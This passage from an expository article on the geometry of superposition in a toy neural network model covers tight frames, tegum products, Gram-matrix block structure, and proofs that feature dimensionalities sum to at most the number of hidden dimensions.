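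Ivanov and colleagues state that d + 1 features forming a tight frame in d dimensions must be a simplex. The reversed triangle is a counterexample to that wording, but not to their formal result, which also requires the vectors to sum to zero. They classify a shape by examining the group's Gram matrix, which retains the signs that D_i discards.

Matching fractions to shapes in the 2022 experiment therefore requires the graphs and weights as well as the plotted values. A value of 2/3 fits a triangle, but it also fits any other tight frame with three features for every two dimensions. For example, six equally long vectors that form a tight frame in four dimensions have dimensionality 2/3, whether or not they split into two triangles.

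### Columns of unequal length

So far all the vectors in a shape have had length 1, but the fractions are the same for any length the vectors share. If the lengths differ within a shape, the features no longer have equal dimensionalities.

For a tight frame with unequal lengths, the sum of squared projections is still the same in every direction. Writing λ for this sum, the argument used for the d/N rule gives

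λ = (1/d) Σⱼ ‖Wⱼ‖² and D_i = ‖W_i‖² / λ

Ivanov and colleagues derive the second equation, which means that the features in a tight frame divide its d dimensions in proportion to their squared lengths. This explains why the weights [1, −1/2] gave 0.8 and 0.2 in the previous section. Any set of vectors on a line that are not all zero is a tight frame in one dimension, and the squared lengths 1 and 1/4 are in the ratio 4 to 1.

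In two or more dimensions, lengthening one column usually stops the vectors from forming a tight frame. Suppose the first column of an equilateral triangle grows to a squared length of 1.2 while the other two stay at length 1 and all the angles stay at 120 degrees. The squared projections then sum to 1.7 along the longer column and 1.5 at right angles to it. The first feature's dimensionality rises from 2/3 to 1.2/1.7, or about 0.706, and the other two fall from 2/3 to about 0.645.

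Changing the angles can make the frame tight again. If the two shorter columns each point 116.6 degrees away from the longer one, instead of 120, the sum becomes 1.6 in every direction. The dimensionalities are then 1.2/1.6 = 3/4 for the first feature and 1/1.6 = 5/8 for the other two. A tetrahedron also gives 3/4, although here there are only three features and they lie in a plane. The 5/8 values can be used to tell the two arrangements apart.

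More generally, a plane triangle can give the longer column any dimensionality between 2/3 and 1 and still be a tight frame. A shape's features cluster at one fraction only if its columns are equally long, or nearly so. This is plausible when the features are uniform, because nothing in the data would cause one corner of a triangle to be stored more strongly than another.

### Fractions that did not appear as lines

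The rule allows many more fractions than the five in the experiment. A tight frame of N unit vectors exists in d dimensions whenever N is at least d, so any fraction d/N between 0 and 1 is possible. For example, the umbrella gives each feature 3/5 of a dimension. Before scaling to unit length, the squared projections of its five vectors sum to 5/2 in every horizontal direction, and a height of 1/√2 makes the vertical sum 5 × 1/2 = 5/2 as well.

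Some other regular shapes have fractions for which Elhage and colleagues did not identify a line:

| Shape | Features N | Dimensions d | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-dimensional simplex | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| Regular hexagon | 6 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Regular heptagon | 7 | 2 | 2/7 |
| Regular octagon | 8 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Icosahedron | 12 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Dodecahedron | 20 | 3 | 3/20 |

These shapes satisfy the rule, just as the observed ones do. In the hexagon, a feature has inner products of 1/2 with two others, −1/2 with two more and −1 with the opposite corner, so the squares add up to 1 + 4 × 1/4 + 1 = 3. In the icosahedron, a feature has inner products of 1/√5 with five others, −1/√5 with another five and −1 with the opposite corner, so the squares add up to 1 + 10 × 1/5 + 1 = 4.

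The geometry of tight frames therefore cannot explain their absence from the list of lines. Positive interference is a plausible cause for the hexagon and the icosahedron. Without a bias, one active feature in a hexagon makes two others appear 50% active, compared with 31% in a pentagon. In an icosahedron, it makes five others appear about 45% active. The four-dimensional simplex has no positive interference, so its absence needs a different explanation. Each of its features takes up 4/5 of a dimension, so a model that used only this shape would store five features for every four dimensions, whereas one that used only digons would store eight.

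## How a configuration splits into orthogonal subspaces

In a triangular bipyramid, the triangle and the digon lie in perpendicular subspaces, so the d/N rule holds for each separately but not for the whole shape. Elhage and colleagues recognised that this kind of split results from the tegum product, a known operation on polytopes. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, such as a line segment, a polygon or a polyhedron.

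### The tegum product

The tegum product combines a polytope P in p dimensions with a polytope Q in q dimensions. Both must contain the origin in their interior. Each corner v of P becomes the point (v, 0) in p + q dimensions, with q zeros added. Each corner u of Q becomes (0, u), with p zeros added. The product is the convex hull of all these points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. P and Q are called its tegum factors, and a product can have any number of them.

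The inner product of (v, 0) and (0, u) is always zero, so if the corners are feature directions, features in different factors don't interfere.

Gleason and Hubard (2016), in *Products of abstract polytopes*, call the tegum product the direct sum, and other mathematicians call it the free sum. When both factors have two or more dimensions, the result is also called a duopyramid, or a fusil, after a diamond shape in heraldry. "Tegum" comes from Latin. Richard Klitzing, in *Different Products, occuring with Polytopes*, explains it as the skin of a tent, since the convex hull stretches over the factors and leaves them inside. In a triangular bipyramid, for example, the triangle is a cross-section through the middle rather than a face.

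The tegum product is dual to the more familiar Cartesian product, which has a corner for every pair of corners, one from P and one from Q. The Cartesian product of a triangle and a line segment is a triangular prism, with six corners and five faces. Their tegum product is a triangular bipyramid, with five corners and six faces, because duality swaps corners and faces. Duality also relates the cube, which is the Cartesian product of three line segments, to the octahedron, which is their tegum product. The tegum product suits features because each corner represents one feature, and a group of three features and a group of two make five in total.

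The position of the origin matters because inner products depend on it. If the triangle of a bipyramid moves up by 0.2 towards one pole, the solid is still a bipyramid, but each corner of the triangle now has an inner product of 0.2 with the upper pole and −0.2 with the lower one. Gleason and Hubard prove that a polytope splits into direct-sum factors in only one way, but their theorem concerns abstract polytopes, which are defined by how corners, edges and faces meet, without lengths or angles. The shifted bipyramid therefore still has a triangle and a segment as its factors in their sense, but the toy model also requires the triangle's corners to be orthogonal to the poles.

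### Three examples in coordinates

The columns of a triangular bipyramid, with the triangle in the horizontal plane and the digon on the vertical axis, are

W₁ = (1, 0, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2, 0), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2, 0), W₄ = (0, 0, 1), W₅ = (0, 0, −1)

Their Gram matrix is

| | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | W₄ | W₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W₁** | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **W₂** | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
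| **W₃** | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **W₄** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **W₅** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The non-zero entries form two square blocks along the diagonal. The upper block is the Gram matrix of the triangle and the lower block is that of the digon. Because the matrix is block-diagonal, the network behaves like two separate smaller networks. Suppose feature 1 is active with value 0.8 and feature 4 with value 0.5. With zero bias, the outputs before the ReLU are 0.8, −0.4, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is exact even though two features are active at once. Two active features in the same block would have reduced each other's outputs.

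The blocks also explain why there is no line at 3/5. A feature's dimensionality depends only on its own block, because the zeros in the rest of its row add nothing to the sum of squares. The triangle's features therefore stay at 2/3 and the digon's at 1/2, and 3/5 is only the average over all five features.

In a pentagonal bipyramid, a regular pentagon replaces the triangle:

(1, 0, 0), (0.309, ±0.951, 0), (−0.809, ±0.588, 0), (0, 0, ±1)

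The Gram matrix of the pentagonal bipyramid has a 5-by-5 block and a 2-by-2 block. Dividing three dimensions equally among seven features would give each of them 3/7, or about 0.429. Elhage and colleagues observed five features at 2/5 and two at 1/2, which average (5 × 2/5 + 2 × 1/2) / 7 = 3/7. An equal split was geometrically possible. Seven vectors with their tips evenly spaced around a unit circle, raised 1/√2 above the origin, each have a dimensionality of exactly 3/7, just as five vectors arranged this way each have 3/5. In the pentagonal bipyramid, the polar features have a higher dimensionality than the equatorial ones, whereas in the triangular bipyramid they have a lower one.

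An octahedron has its corners at (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1). It is the tegum product of three digons, and its Gram matrix has three blocks of the form

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| | 1 | −1 |
| | −1 | 1 |

A split shows up in the plotted values of D_i only if the factors give different fractions. Elhage and colleagues observed that the lines split for non-uniform polyhedra, in which some corners have different surroundings from others. An octahedron is uniform but still consists of separate factors. All its features have dimensionality 1/2, so the plot doesn't show the split.

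The edges of these solids differ from the lines in the graphs that Elhage and colleagues drew. In a tegum product, an edge joins every corner of one factor to every corner of the other. All 12 edges of the octahedron therefore join perpendicular features, which don't interfere. The three pairs that do interfere are at opposite corners, which no edge joins.

### Why some perpendicular pairs are not enough

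A set of features splits only if it can be divided into two groups so that every feature in one group is perpendicular to every feature in the other. The corners of a regular hexagon are separated by angles of 60, 120 or 180 degrees, so no two are perpendicular and the hexagon forms a single factor.

A regular octagon does not split, even though each corner is perpendicular to two others and the eight corners form two squares, each of which would split into digons on its own. The corners at 0 and 90 degrees both have an inner product of about 0.71 with the corner at 45 degrees, so all three must belong to the same group. The same holds for each pair of neighbours around the octagon, so all eight corners belong to that group.

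The regular pentagon and every regular polygon with more corners are single factors, because a plane can only split into two perpendicular lines, and a line through the origin contains only two unit vectors. A product in the plane therefore has at most four corners, and the only one with four is the square.

In three dimensions, one of the factors must be a line, so a solid that splits must be a bipyramid. The octahedron is a bipyramid over a square. The tetrahedron and the square antiprism are not bipyramids, so each is a single factor.

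Three features in a plane show how misleading the fractions can be without the inner products. Take

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (0, 1), W₃ = (−1/√2, −1/√2)

In a set of three unit vectors, the first two are perpendicular, but the third has an inner product of about −0.71 with each of them, so the set doesn't split into orthogonal subspaces. The squared entries in the three rows of the Gram matrix sum to 3/2, 3/2 and 2, so the dimensionalities are the reciprocals, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/2. On a scatter plot of dimensionality, these points would fall on the lines for triangles and digons, though the set contains neither.

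### Recovering the factors from trained weights

In two or three dimensions one can plot the columns and look at them. With 30 dimensions, finding the factors takes a calculation. It treats each feature as a node in a network of interference and looks for groups of nodes with no links between them:

1. Drop every column whose length is close to zero, since the model has not learned that feature.
2. Compute the Gram matrix of the remaining columns. If their lengths differ, scale them to length 1 first, so that the entries are cosines of angles.
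3. Choose a threshold and link two features if the size of their inner product, ignoring the sign, is above it. The sign has to go because the two features of a digon have an inner product of −1.
4. Find the connected components. Start from any feature, add everything linked to it, then everything linked to those features, and so on until nothing new appears. Repeat from a feature that is not yet in a component.
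5. For each component, find the rank d of its block of the Gram matrix, which is the number of eigenvalues clearly above zero, and count its features, N. Then compare each feature's D_i, calculated from its full row, with d/N.

The fourth step uses the principle, stated by Elhage and colleagues, that two parts of the interference graph are disconnected if and only if they belong to different tegum factors. With exact weights and a threshold of zero, the graph's connected components give the unique finest division into perpendicular groups.

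For the triangular bipyramid, the procedure finds one component with three features and rank 2 and another with two features and rank 1. The expected fractions, 2/3 and 1/2, agree with D_i. The fifth step is necessary because a list of components identifies which features belong together but not what shape they form. A component of five features could be a pentagon, with rank 2, or a four-dimensional simplex, with rank 4.

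In a larger model, most entries of the Gram matrix are zero. For example, a model with 10 pentagons and 10 digons has 70 learned features, so the matrix has 4,900 entries, of which only 290 are non-zero.

### Why the order of the features hides the blocks

The blocks in the 5-by-5 table are visible because the triangle's features are listed before the digon's. Nothing in training produces this order. When the features are uniform, swapping any two leaves the loss unchanged, so which features end up in the same subspace depends on the random starting weights and training data.

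Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same bipyramid, naming the features of the triangle rock, paper and scissors and those of the digon heads and tails. If the features arrive in a mixed order, the Gram matrix becomes

| | Rock | Heads | Paper | Tails | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| **Heads** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Paper** | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 |
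| **Tails** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The geometry is the same, but the blocks now form a chequered pattern. With five features, 24 of the 120 possible orders keep the members of each group together. In a model whose 60 learned features form 30 digons, the probability that a random order puts every feature next to its partner is about 1 in 3 × 10⁴⁰.

Shuffling the features doesn't affect the component search, because it renames the nodes without changing the links between them. Grouping the features by component then makes the blocks visible again.

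The frame operator F = WWᵀ avoids the problem in a different way. It is a sum with one term for each feature, F = Σᵢ WᵢWᵢᵀ, and the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference. For the bipyramid in the coordinates above, F is a 3-by-3 matrix with 3/2, 3/2 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ivanov and colleagues write it as

F = (3/2) P_triangle + 2 P_digon

where P_triangle projects onto the plane of the triangle and P_digon onto the line of the digon. The two subspaces are eigenspaces of F, meaning that F multiplies every vector in them by the same number, 3/2 or 2. The reciprocals of these numbers are the dimensionalities, 2/3 and 1/2. A rotation of the hidden space turns the eigenspaces along with the columns but leaves the eigenvalues as they were.

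F can separate a triangle from a digon because their eigenvalues differ, but it can't separate two digons or two triangles from each other. In a model with 30 perpendicular digons, F is 2 times the identity matrix, so every direction in the space is an eigenvector and F contains no information about which features form pairs, whereas the Gram matrix does.

### How the threshold can mislead

The columns of a trained model are never exactly perpendicular, so the threshold has to be above zero. If it is too low, small errors link groups that are really separate. Suppose two digons lie on lines 88 degrees apart instead of 90. Features in different digons then have inner products of about 0.035, and a threshold of 0.03 merges the two pairs into one component of four. Each feature's dimensionality falls only from 0.5 to 0.4994.

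A single link merges two components, and the errors add up in a large model. For example, 30 digons lie on 30 lines, which form 435 pairs. If 29 of those pairs are far enough from perpendicular and connect the lines in a chain, the search returns all 60 features as one component.

A threshold that is too high breaks a shape into pieces. The features of a tetrahedron have inner products of −1/3, so a threshold of 0.4 splits it into four isolated features. A triangle stays connected until the threshold reaches 1/2. Pentagons and square antiprisms stay connected until about 0.8, even though some of their inner products are much smaller, because links between nearly opposite features join the whole shape. For a mixture of the five observed shapes, any threshold above the errors from training and below 1/3 gives the right components. If a model also contained four-dimensional simplices, the upper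 limit would be 1/4.

Trying a range of thresholds is safer than relying on one. If the components stay the same from 0.1 to 0.3, for example, there is a clear gap between the accidental inner products and the real ones. If the components vary as the threshold changes, the model may not have separate groups, or training may have stopped before they formed.

Checking the rank catches many of the remaining mistakes. If the search splits a tetrahedron into four single features, each has rank 1, so the ranks add up to 4 in a three-dimensional space, which is impossible for perpendicular groups. The fractions are also wrong, because a feature on its own should have a dimensionality of 1, but the full row of the Gram matrix gives 3/4. If the search merges a triangle with a digon, d/N is 3/5, and no feature has that dimensionality.

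Neither check detects a merger of identical shapes. If two triangles are counted as one component, it has six features and rank 4, so the expected fraction is 4/6, which matches each feature's dimensionality of 2/3. The mistake is visible only in the component's Gram matrix, where the entries between the two triangles are all close to zero.

Unlearned features cause a different problem if their columns are kept during scaling to length 1. A column of length 0.01 has almost no effect on the network, but scaling makes it as long as the others. If it points in a random direction in a space with 30 digons, its inner products with the learned features have a typical size of 0.18. At a threshold of 0.2, it would link to about eight of the digons and merge them. The procedure therefore drops unlearned columns first.

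### The conjecture about higher dimensions

The Thomson problem concerns electrons on a sphere in three dimensions. In the main experiment, the learned features are points on or near a sphere in 30 dimensions, so it is not obvious why tetrahedra and square antiprisms should appear there. Elhage and colleagues suggest that tegum products are the reason. Some solutions in three dimensions are products of smaller ones: five electrons form a triangle and a digon, six form three digons, and seven form a pentagon and a digon. Solutions in higher dimensions may likewise often be products of solutions in one, two and three dimensions.

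If this is right, arranging features in a large space reduces to choosing from a short list of small shapes. For example, a model could fill its 30 dimensions with four tetrahedra, three triangles and 12 digons. It would store 49 features, 16 with dimensionality 3/4, nine with 2/3 and 24 with 1/2. Each feature would interfere with at most three others.

Elhage and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and they allow for exceptions by writing "perhaps" and "often". The analogy with three dimensions only partly supports it. Eight electrons form a square antiprism and twelve form an icosahedron, and neither shape splits into orthogonal subspaces. A factor of a three-dimensional product can't have more than two dimensions, so finding small factors in three dimensions is weak evidence that they would be small in 30, where much larger ones would fit.

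The observed fractions are better evidence, since all five match shapes with at most three dimensions and there is no line at 4/5 for the four-dimensional simplex. However, a higher-dimensional factor can produce the same fraction as a smaller one. Six unit vectors in four dimensions can be arranged so that each has an inner product of −1/4 with two of the others, 1/4 with another two and 1/2 with the last. For each vector, the squared inner products, including the one with itself, add up to 1 + 4/16 + 1/4 = 3/2, so every feature has dimensionality 2/3. These six features would lie on the line for triangles, but no two of them are perpendicular, so they form a single four-dimensional factor. The toy model is unlikely to learn this arrangement because of its positive interference. Testing the conjecture still requires the rank of every component in the trained weights, and a single component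 of rank 4 or more would be an exception.

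## What follows when the fractions add up to the number of dimensions

In a triangular bipyramid, three features have dimensionality 2/3 and two have 1/2, which adds up to 3, the number of dimensions. In a model with 10 pentagons and 10 digons, the sum is 50 × 2/5 + 20 × 1/2 = 30, again the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues noticed the same pattern in trained models. They wrote that the dimensionalities seem to add up to the number of dimensions, m, when the features are "packed efficiently" in some sense, but they did not define efficient packing or prove the rule.

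Later work proved that the sum cannot exceed m and identified the weights that reach this limit. When the sum equals m, a condition called capacity saturation, the features must form mutually perpendicular tight frames.

### Why the sum cannot exceed m

The proof uses the eigenvectors of the frame operator F = WWᵀ. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Because F is symmetric, the hidden space has m perpendicular axes that are all eigenvectors of F. Let λₖ be the eigenvalue for axis k, and let cₖ be the component of W_i along that axis.

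The eigenvalue λₖ equals the sum of the squared projections of all the columns onto axis k. If it is zero, no column has a component along that axis, and the axis can be left out of the sums below. The number of axes that remain is the rank of W. In these coordinates,

‖W_i‖² = Σₖ cₖ²

W_iᵀFW_i = Σₖ λₖcₖ²

W_iᵀF⁺W_i = Σₖ cₖ²/λₖ

The second quantity is the sum of squared inner products in the formula for dimensionality, so D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / W_iᵀFW_i. The third contains the pseudoinverse F⁺, which divides by each non-zero eigenvalue where F multiplies by it. Its value is the leverage score of feature i, written ℓ_i. The proof then takes three steps:

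1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that (Σ aₖbₖ)² is at most (Σ aₖ²)(Σ bₖ²). Setting aₖ = √λₖ cₖ and bₖ = cₖ/√λₖ gives ‖W_i‖⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀFW_i)(W_iᵀF⁺W_i).
2. Dividing both sides by W_iᵀFW_i gives D_i ≤ ℓ_i.
3. Now add the leverage scores of all the features. On axis k, the squared components of the columns add up to λₖ, and dividing by λₖ gives 1. Each axis therefore contributes 1, and the leverage scores add up to the rank of W.

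The dimensionalities therefore add up to at most the rank of W, which is at most m.

The two sides of the inequality in the first step are equal only if the list aₖ is a multiple of the list bₖ. This requires λₖ to be the same on every axis where W_i has a component, which means that W_i is an eigenvector of F. The sum of the D_i equals the rank exactly when every non-zero column is an eigenvector of F.

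Ivanov and colleagues prove the bound in this way, in more abstract language. They define a feature's spectral measure as the share of its squared length in each eigenspace. D_i is then the feature's squared length divided by the average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares. A feature reaches its limit when it lies entirely in one eigenspace, a condition they call spectral localization.

### Three features that fall short

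Three unit vectors in a plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, do not reach the limit. Their frame operator has eigenvalue 2 along the 45-degree line and 1 perpendicular to it.

| Direction | D_i | Leverage score ℓ_i |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 45° | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 90° | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Sum | 11/6 | 2 |

The vector at 45 degrees is an eigenvector, so its dimensionality equals its leverage score. The other two vectors lie halfway between the eigenvectors, and each has a dimensionality 1/12 below its leverage score. Reversing the 45-degree vector gives the three-feature example from the previous section, which has the same dimensionalities.

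Both sets produce values of 2/3 and 1/2 without containing a triangle or a digon. The problem is easy to see from the sum for these three features, but it could go unnoticed in a larger model. If 28 digons filled the other 28 dimensions of a 30-dimensional space, the total would be 29.83.

### From one sum to orthogonal groups

Ivanov and colleagues assume that a model has reached saturation and derive the rest of the structure from the fact that every column is an eigenvector.

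Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so features with different eigenvalues cannot interfere. Within the subspace spanned by a group of features that share an eigenvalue λ, F multiplies every vector by λ. Columns from other groups have no component in that subspace, so the squared projections of the group's own columns onto any direction in it must add up to λ, which is the definition of a tight frame.

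The dimensionality of each feature is then

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / λ

This is the formula for a tight frame from the section on shapes, but here the tight frame follows from the sum. The formula can be tested by plotting D_i against squared length. The features in a group should lie on a straight line through the origin with slope 1/λ. If their lengths are equal, each has dimensionality d/N.

Conversely, the dimensionalities add up to m whenever the features form tight frames in perpendicular subspaces that together fill the hidden space. This is why they sum to m for digons, bipyramids, mixtures of pentagons and digons, and the weights [1, −1/2], whose dimensionalities are 0.8 and 0.2.

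### The sum in 3,200 trained models

The theorem applies to trained networks only if they reach or nearly reach saturation. To test whether they do, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 copies of the 2022 model with n = 1,024 equally important and equally sparse features. They used 32 evenly spaced values of m from 16 to 512 and 50 values of the sparsity from 0 to 0.99, with two random seeds for each combination. They report that the dimensionalities added up to approximately m throughout.

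They also tested the straight-line prediction by measuring, for each group of features, how much of the features' squared length fell in a single eigenspace and how closely the slope of the fitted line matched 1/λ. The match was better at low sparsity. At high sparsity, some features had components in several eigenspaces, and the fractions added up to slightly less than m even though W still had full rank. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, which is stronger when features are dense and pushes them into tighter configurations.

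At low sparsity, however, the result can hold without polytopes, because the network can behave like the linear model described earlier, for which F is the identity matrix. The sum is then exactly m, and each feature lies in the only eigenspace. Strong localization at low sparsity is therefore partly what we would expect from models that have not formed any polytopes.

At the sparse end, unfinished training could explain some of the shortfall, since models learn very sparse features slowly.

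### Why a sum close to m is a weak test

Random weights provide a baseline. If n columns point in random directions in m dimensions, each has a dimensionality of about m/(m + n − 1). With 1,024 features and 16 hidden dimensions, these add up to about 15.8, which is within 2% of the limit before any training. With the same number of features and 512 hidden dimensions, they add up to only about 342. A sum close to m is therefore informative for the wide models in the sweep, but not very informative for the narrow ones unless it is extremely close.

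The reason is that many random vectors fill a small space almost evenly, so the eigenvalues of F are close together. A feature can then have components in many eigenspaces at little cost. Ivanov and colleagues make this precise. If the eigenvalues of the eigenspaces that a feature occupies all lie between a and b, the relative gap between D_i and its leverage score is at most

((b − a)/(b + a))²

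In the example with three vectors, a = 1 and b = 2, so the relative gap is at most 1/9. The vectors at 0 and 90 degrees reach this bound, since 2/3 is less than 3/4 by 1/12, which is 1/9 of 3/4.

The eigenvalues of the observed shapes are also fairly close together. With unit columns, the eigenvalue is 2 for digons and 5/2 for pentagons. A feature with half its squared length in a digon eigenspace and half in a pentagon eigenspace has a dimensionality of 0.444, only 1.2% below its leverage score. Twenty unit vectors in nine dimensions can all have their squared lengths split this way. Their dimensionalities then add up to 8.89 instead of 9, even though no vector has a dimensionality of 1/2 or 2/5 or belongs to a digon or a pentagon.

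Ivanov and colleagues also bound how much of the space such features can occupy. If the sum is at least (1 − ε)m, features with a relative gap of τ or more hold at most a fraction ε/τ of the total leverage. For example, if the sum is 99% of m, features that fall at least 10% short hold at most a tenth of the dimensions. This limits their share of the space but not their number, because a feature with a very short column has very little leverage. The bound is nearly useless at 99% for the features that were half in a digon eigenspace and half in a pentagon eigenspace, since it allows them about four fifths of the space.

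A sum close to m therefore has to be considered together with the individual values of D_i and the inner products. The sum alone would not rule out features divided evenly between the two eigenspaces, but sharp clusters of equal-length features at D_i = 1/2 and 2/5 would be hard to reconcile with that division.

### What exact saturation leaves open

The fractions can add up to exactly the number of dimensions even when the features are arranged nothing like those in the 2022 experiment. For example, 400 unit vectors can be spread evenly over 30 dimensions as a single tight frame. Every feature then has a dimensionality of 30/400 = 0.075, and the sum is 400 × 0.075 = 30. This arrangement satisfies the theorem with all 400 features in one group.

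Such a model would perform very differently from one with 30 digons. For each feature, the squared inner products with the other 399 add up to 40/3 − 1, or about 12.3, so a typical inner product has magnitude 0.18 or so. One active feature would produce small false signals in most of the others. In a digon, an active feature affects only its partner, and the ReLU removes that signal. Both models use all their capacity, so saturation cannot explain why training produces the digons.

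The theorem also sorts features only by eigenvalue, so it puts 30 perpendicular digons in a single group of 60 features. It shows that this group is a tight frame, but 60 unit vectors that form one inseparable block can also be a tight frame.

Ivanov and colleagues describe their results as a complete account of the geometries in the toy model. To identify the shape of a group, they compare the eigenspaces of its Gram matrix with those of a candidate shape, using a classification of symmetric patterns called association schemes. Eigenvalues alone are not enough, because three digons and the six axes of an icosahedron both have Gram matrices with eigenvalues 2 and 0, each occurring three times. The method can describe a shape after training, but it does not predict which shape training will produce.

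### The 2022 proof and its freedom to choose fractions

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) had already established most of this structure in October 2022, a month after the original report. It uses the word "capacity" for what Elhage and colleagues call dimensionality, and also gives the quantity a statistical meaning. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, then D_i is the squared correlation between feature i and its output before the bias and ReLU. This is the fraction of variance that the linear part of the model preserves.

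Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, and they describe every matrix that reaches this limit. Any such matrix can be made block-diagonal by rotating the hidden space and reordering the features. Each block is then a multiple of a semi-orthogonal matrix, which has perpendicular rows of length 1. If a block is √λR, where R is semi-orthogonal, then (√λR)(√λR)ᵀ = λI, so the block's columns form a tight frame. They identify this arrangement with the tegum product.

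The two papers therefore agree about which weights saturate capacity, but they divide the features differently. Scherlis and colleagues begin their proof by splitting the space into as many perpendicular parts as possible, so 30 digons give 30 blocks. Ivanov and colleagues combine all features with the same eigenvalue, which puts the 30 digons in one group. The finer division matches the tegum factors, but it doesn't limit the size of a block, and 400 features in 30 dimensions can form a single block.

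Scherlis and colleagues also prove that saturation does not restrict the individual fractions. For any list of capacities between 0 and 1 that adds up to the number of dimensions, there is a tight frame with those capacities. For example, five features in three dimensions could have capacities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.

Their construction builds a solution for a long list of capacities from a solution for a shorter one. If two of the desired capacities add up to no more than 1, it merges them, solves the smaller problem, and then replaces the merged column with two columns on the same line. The squared lengths of these two columns have the required ratio and add up to the original squared length. If every pair adds up to more than 1, the construction replaces each capacity C with 1 − C and solves that problem instead. The solutions to the two problems form the first D rows and the remaining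 N − D rows of an N-by-N orthogonal matrix, where D is the number of dimensions, so solving one also solves the other.

The theorem does not specify the lengths, and capacities within a block can differ only if the lengths differ. If the lengths are equal, the d/N rule applies again, but this does not determine d or N.

### Saturation and the frame potential

Another way to understand saturation is through the frame potential, the sum of the squared inner products between all pairs of columns, counting each column with itself:

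Σᵢ Σⱼ (W_i · Wⱼ)² = Σₖ λₖ²

This behaves like an energy that is lowest when the vectors fill the space as evenly as possible. For N unit vectors, the minimum is N²/d, the value given in the section on shapes, and only tight frames reach it.

Suppose the columns of W can change direction but not length. If W_i starts to move in a direction t perpendicular to itself, the frame potential changes at the rate 4t · FW_i. This rate is zero for every such t exactly when FW_i points along W_i, so that W_i is an eigenvector of F. When this holds for every column, the arrangement is a critical point, which means that turning the columns slightly does not change the frame potential to first order. By the proof above, these are also the arrangements whose dimensionalities add up to the rank of W.

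A critical point need not be a minimum. The triangular bipyramid is one, but its frame potential is 3 × 3/2 + 2 × 2 = 8.5, while five unit vectors that form a tight frame in three dimensions have a potential of 25/3, or about 8.33. One can lower the bipyramid's potential by tilting both poles towards the same corner of the triangle. If each pole tilts by an angle θ, the potential becomes

8.5 − 2 sin²θ + 8 sin⁴θ

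and it falls to 8.375 at about 21 degrees. Meanwhile the sum of the dimensionalities drops from 3 to about 2.994. Saturation therefore does not single out the arrangement with the least total interference. It includes the best possible arrangement, the umbrella with all five features at 3/5, along with the bipyramid, which is only a saddle point.

The toy model nevertheless learns triangles and digons, and there is no line at 3/5, so its loss must differ from the frame potential in some important way. The difference may lie in false signals that the ReLU does not remove. When the bipyramid's poles are tilted by 21 degrees, both have an inner product of about 0.35 with the corner they lean towards, so a single active feature would cause such a signal. The upright bipyramid has no such signals.

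### A model that saturates without small groups

Scherlis and colleagues studied a network whose loss does contain the frame potential, and it does not form small groups. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has fewer hidden neurons than features, and each neuron squares its input. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best bias, the expected loss is

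(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖W_i‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (W_i · Wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature, which increases with sparsity. The first sum is the loss from storing features at the wrong strength, and the second is interference. The second sum is the same as the frame potential except for the terms that pair a column with itself.

Because each feature's squared inner products determine its capacity, Scherlis and colleagues can rewrite this loss in terms of feature lengths and capacities. Giving a feature more capacity always reduces the loss, at a rate of 2‖W_i‖⁴/C_i², where C_i is its capacity. The best solution therefore uses all the available capacity. This is proven for this model, whereas the evidence for the ReLU model comes from the sweep of trained networks.

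Features can share dimensions when k is above 3. If each feature is either zero or drawn uniformly from a range centered on zero, k is above 3 at densities below 0.6. Equally important features each receive D/N of a dimension, where D is the number of dimensions and N is the number of features. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, each receives 0.075 of a dimension, the same as in the even spread.

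Scherlis and colleagues report that the features sharing dimensions in their model always form one large block. The loss does not favour smaller blocks, because once the lengths of the feature vectors are fixed, it depends only on the sum of their squared inner products. For six equally important features in three dimensions, three digons would therefore have exactly the same loss as the six axes of an icosahedron, or any other tight frame of six equally long vectors.

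In experiments with six features, Scherlis and colleagues varied the sparsity of all six and the importance of one, and measured that one feature's capacity in both kinds of network. In their own network, its capacity changed smoothly between 0 and 1 when features were sparse. In the 2022 model, it stayed close to 1/2 over a large range of settings, which they attribute to digons.

They offer a tentative explanation for the difference. In one large block, a feature's capacity determines its length, apart from a common scale. In separate blocks, the model can adjust each block's lengths independently. Pentagons could then have slightly longer columns than digons in the same network while the total capacity remained saturated. Small blocks add the constraint that the capacities within each block must sum to a whole number.

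This freedom could make small blocks useful, but it does not explain why so many of them are digons, or why an icosahedron's six axes would be worse when all the lengths are equal. The signs of the inner products explain this more directly. Whichever end of each icosahedron axis one chooses, some pairs of features have a positive inner product of about 0.45, while three perpendicular digons have no positive inner products between different features. Squaring the inner products counts positive and negative interference equally, but a ReLU at the output removes negative interference whenever only one feature is active.

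## Why the training loss favours small orthogonal groups

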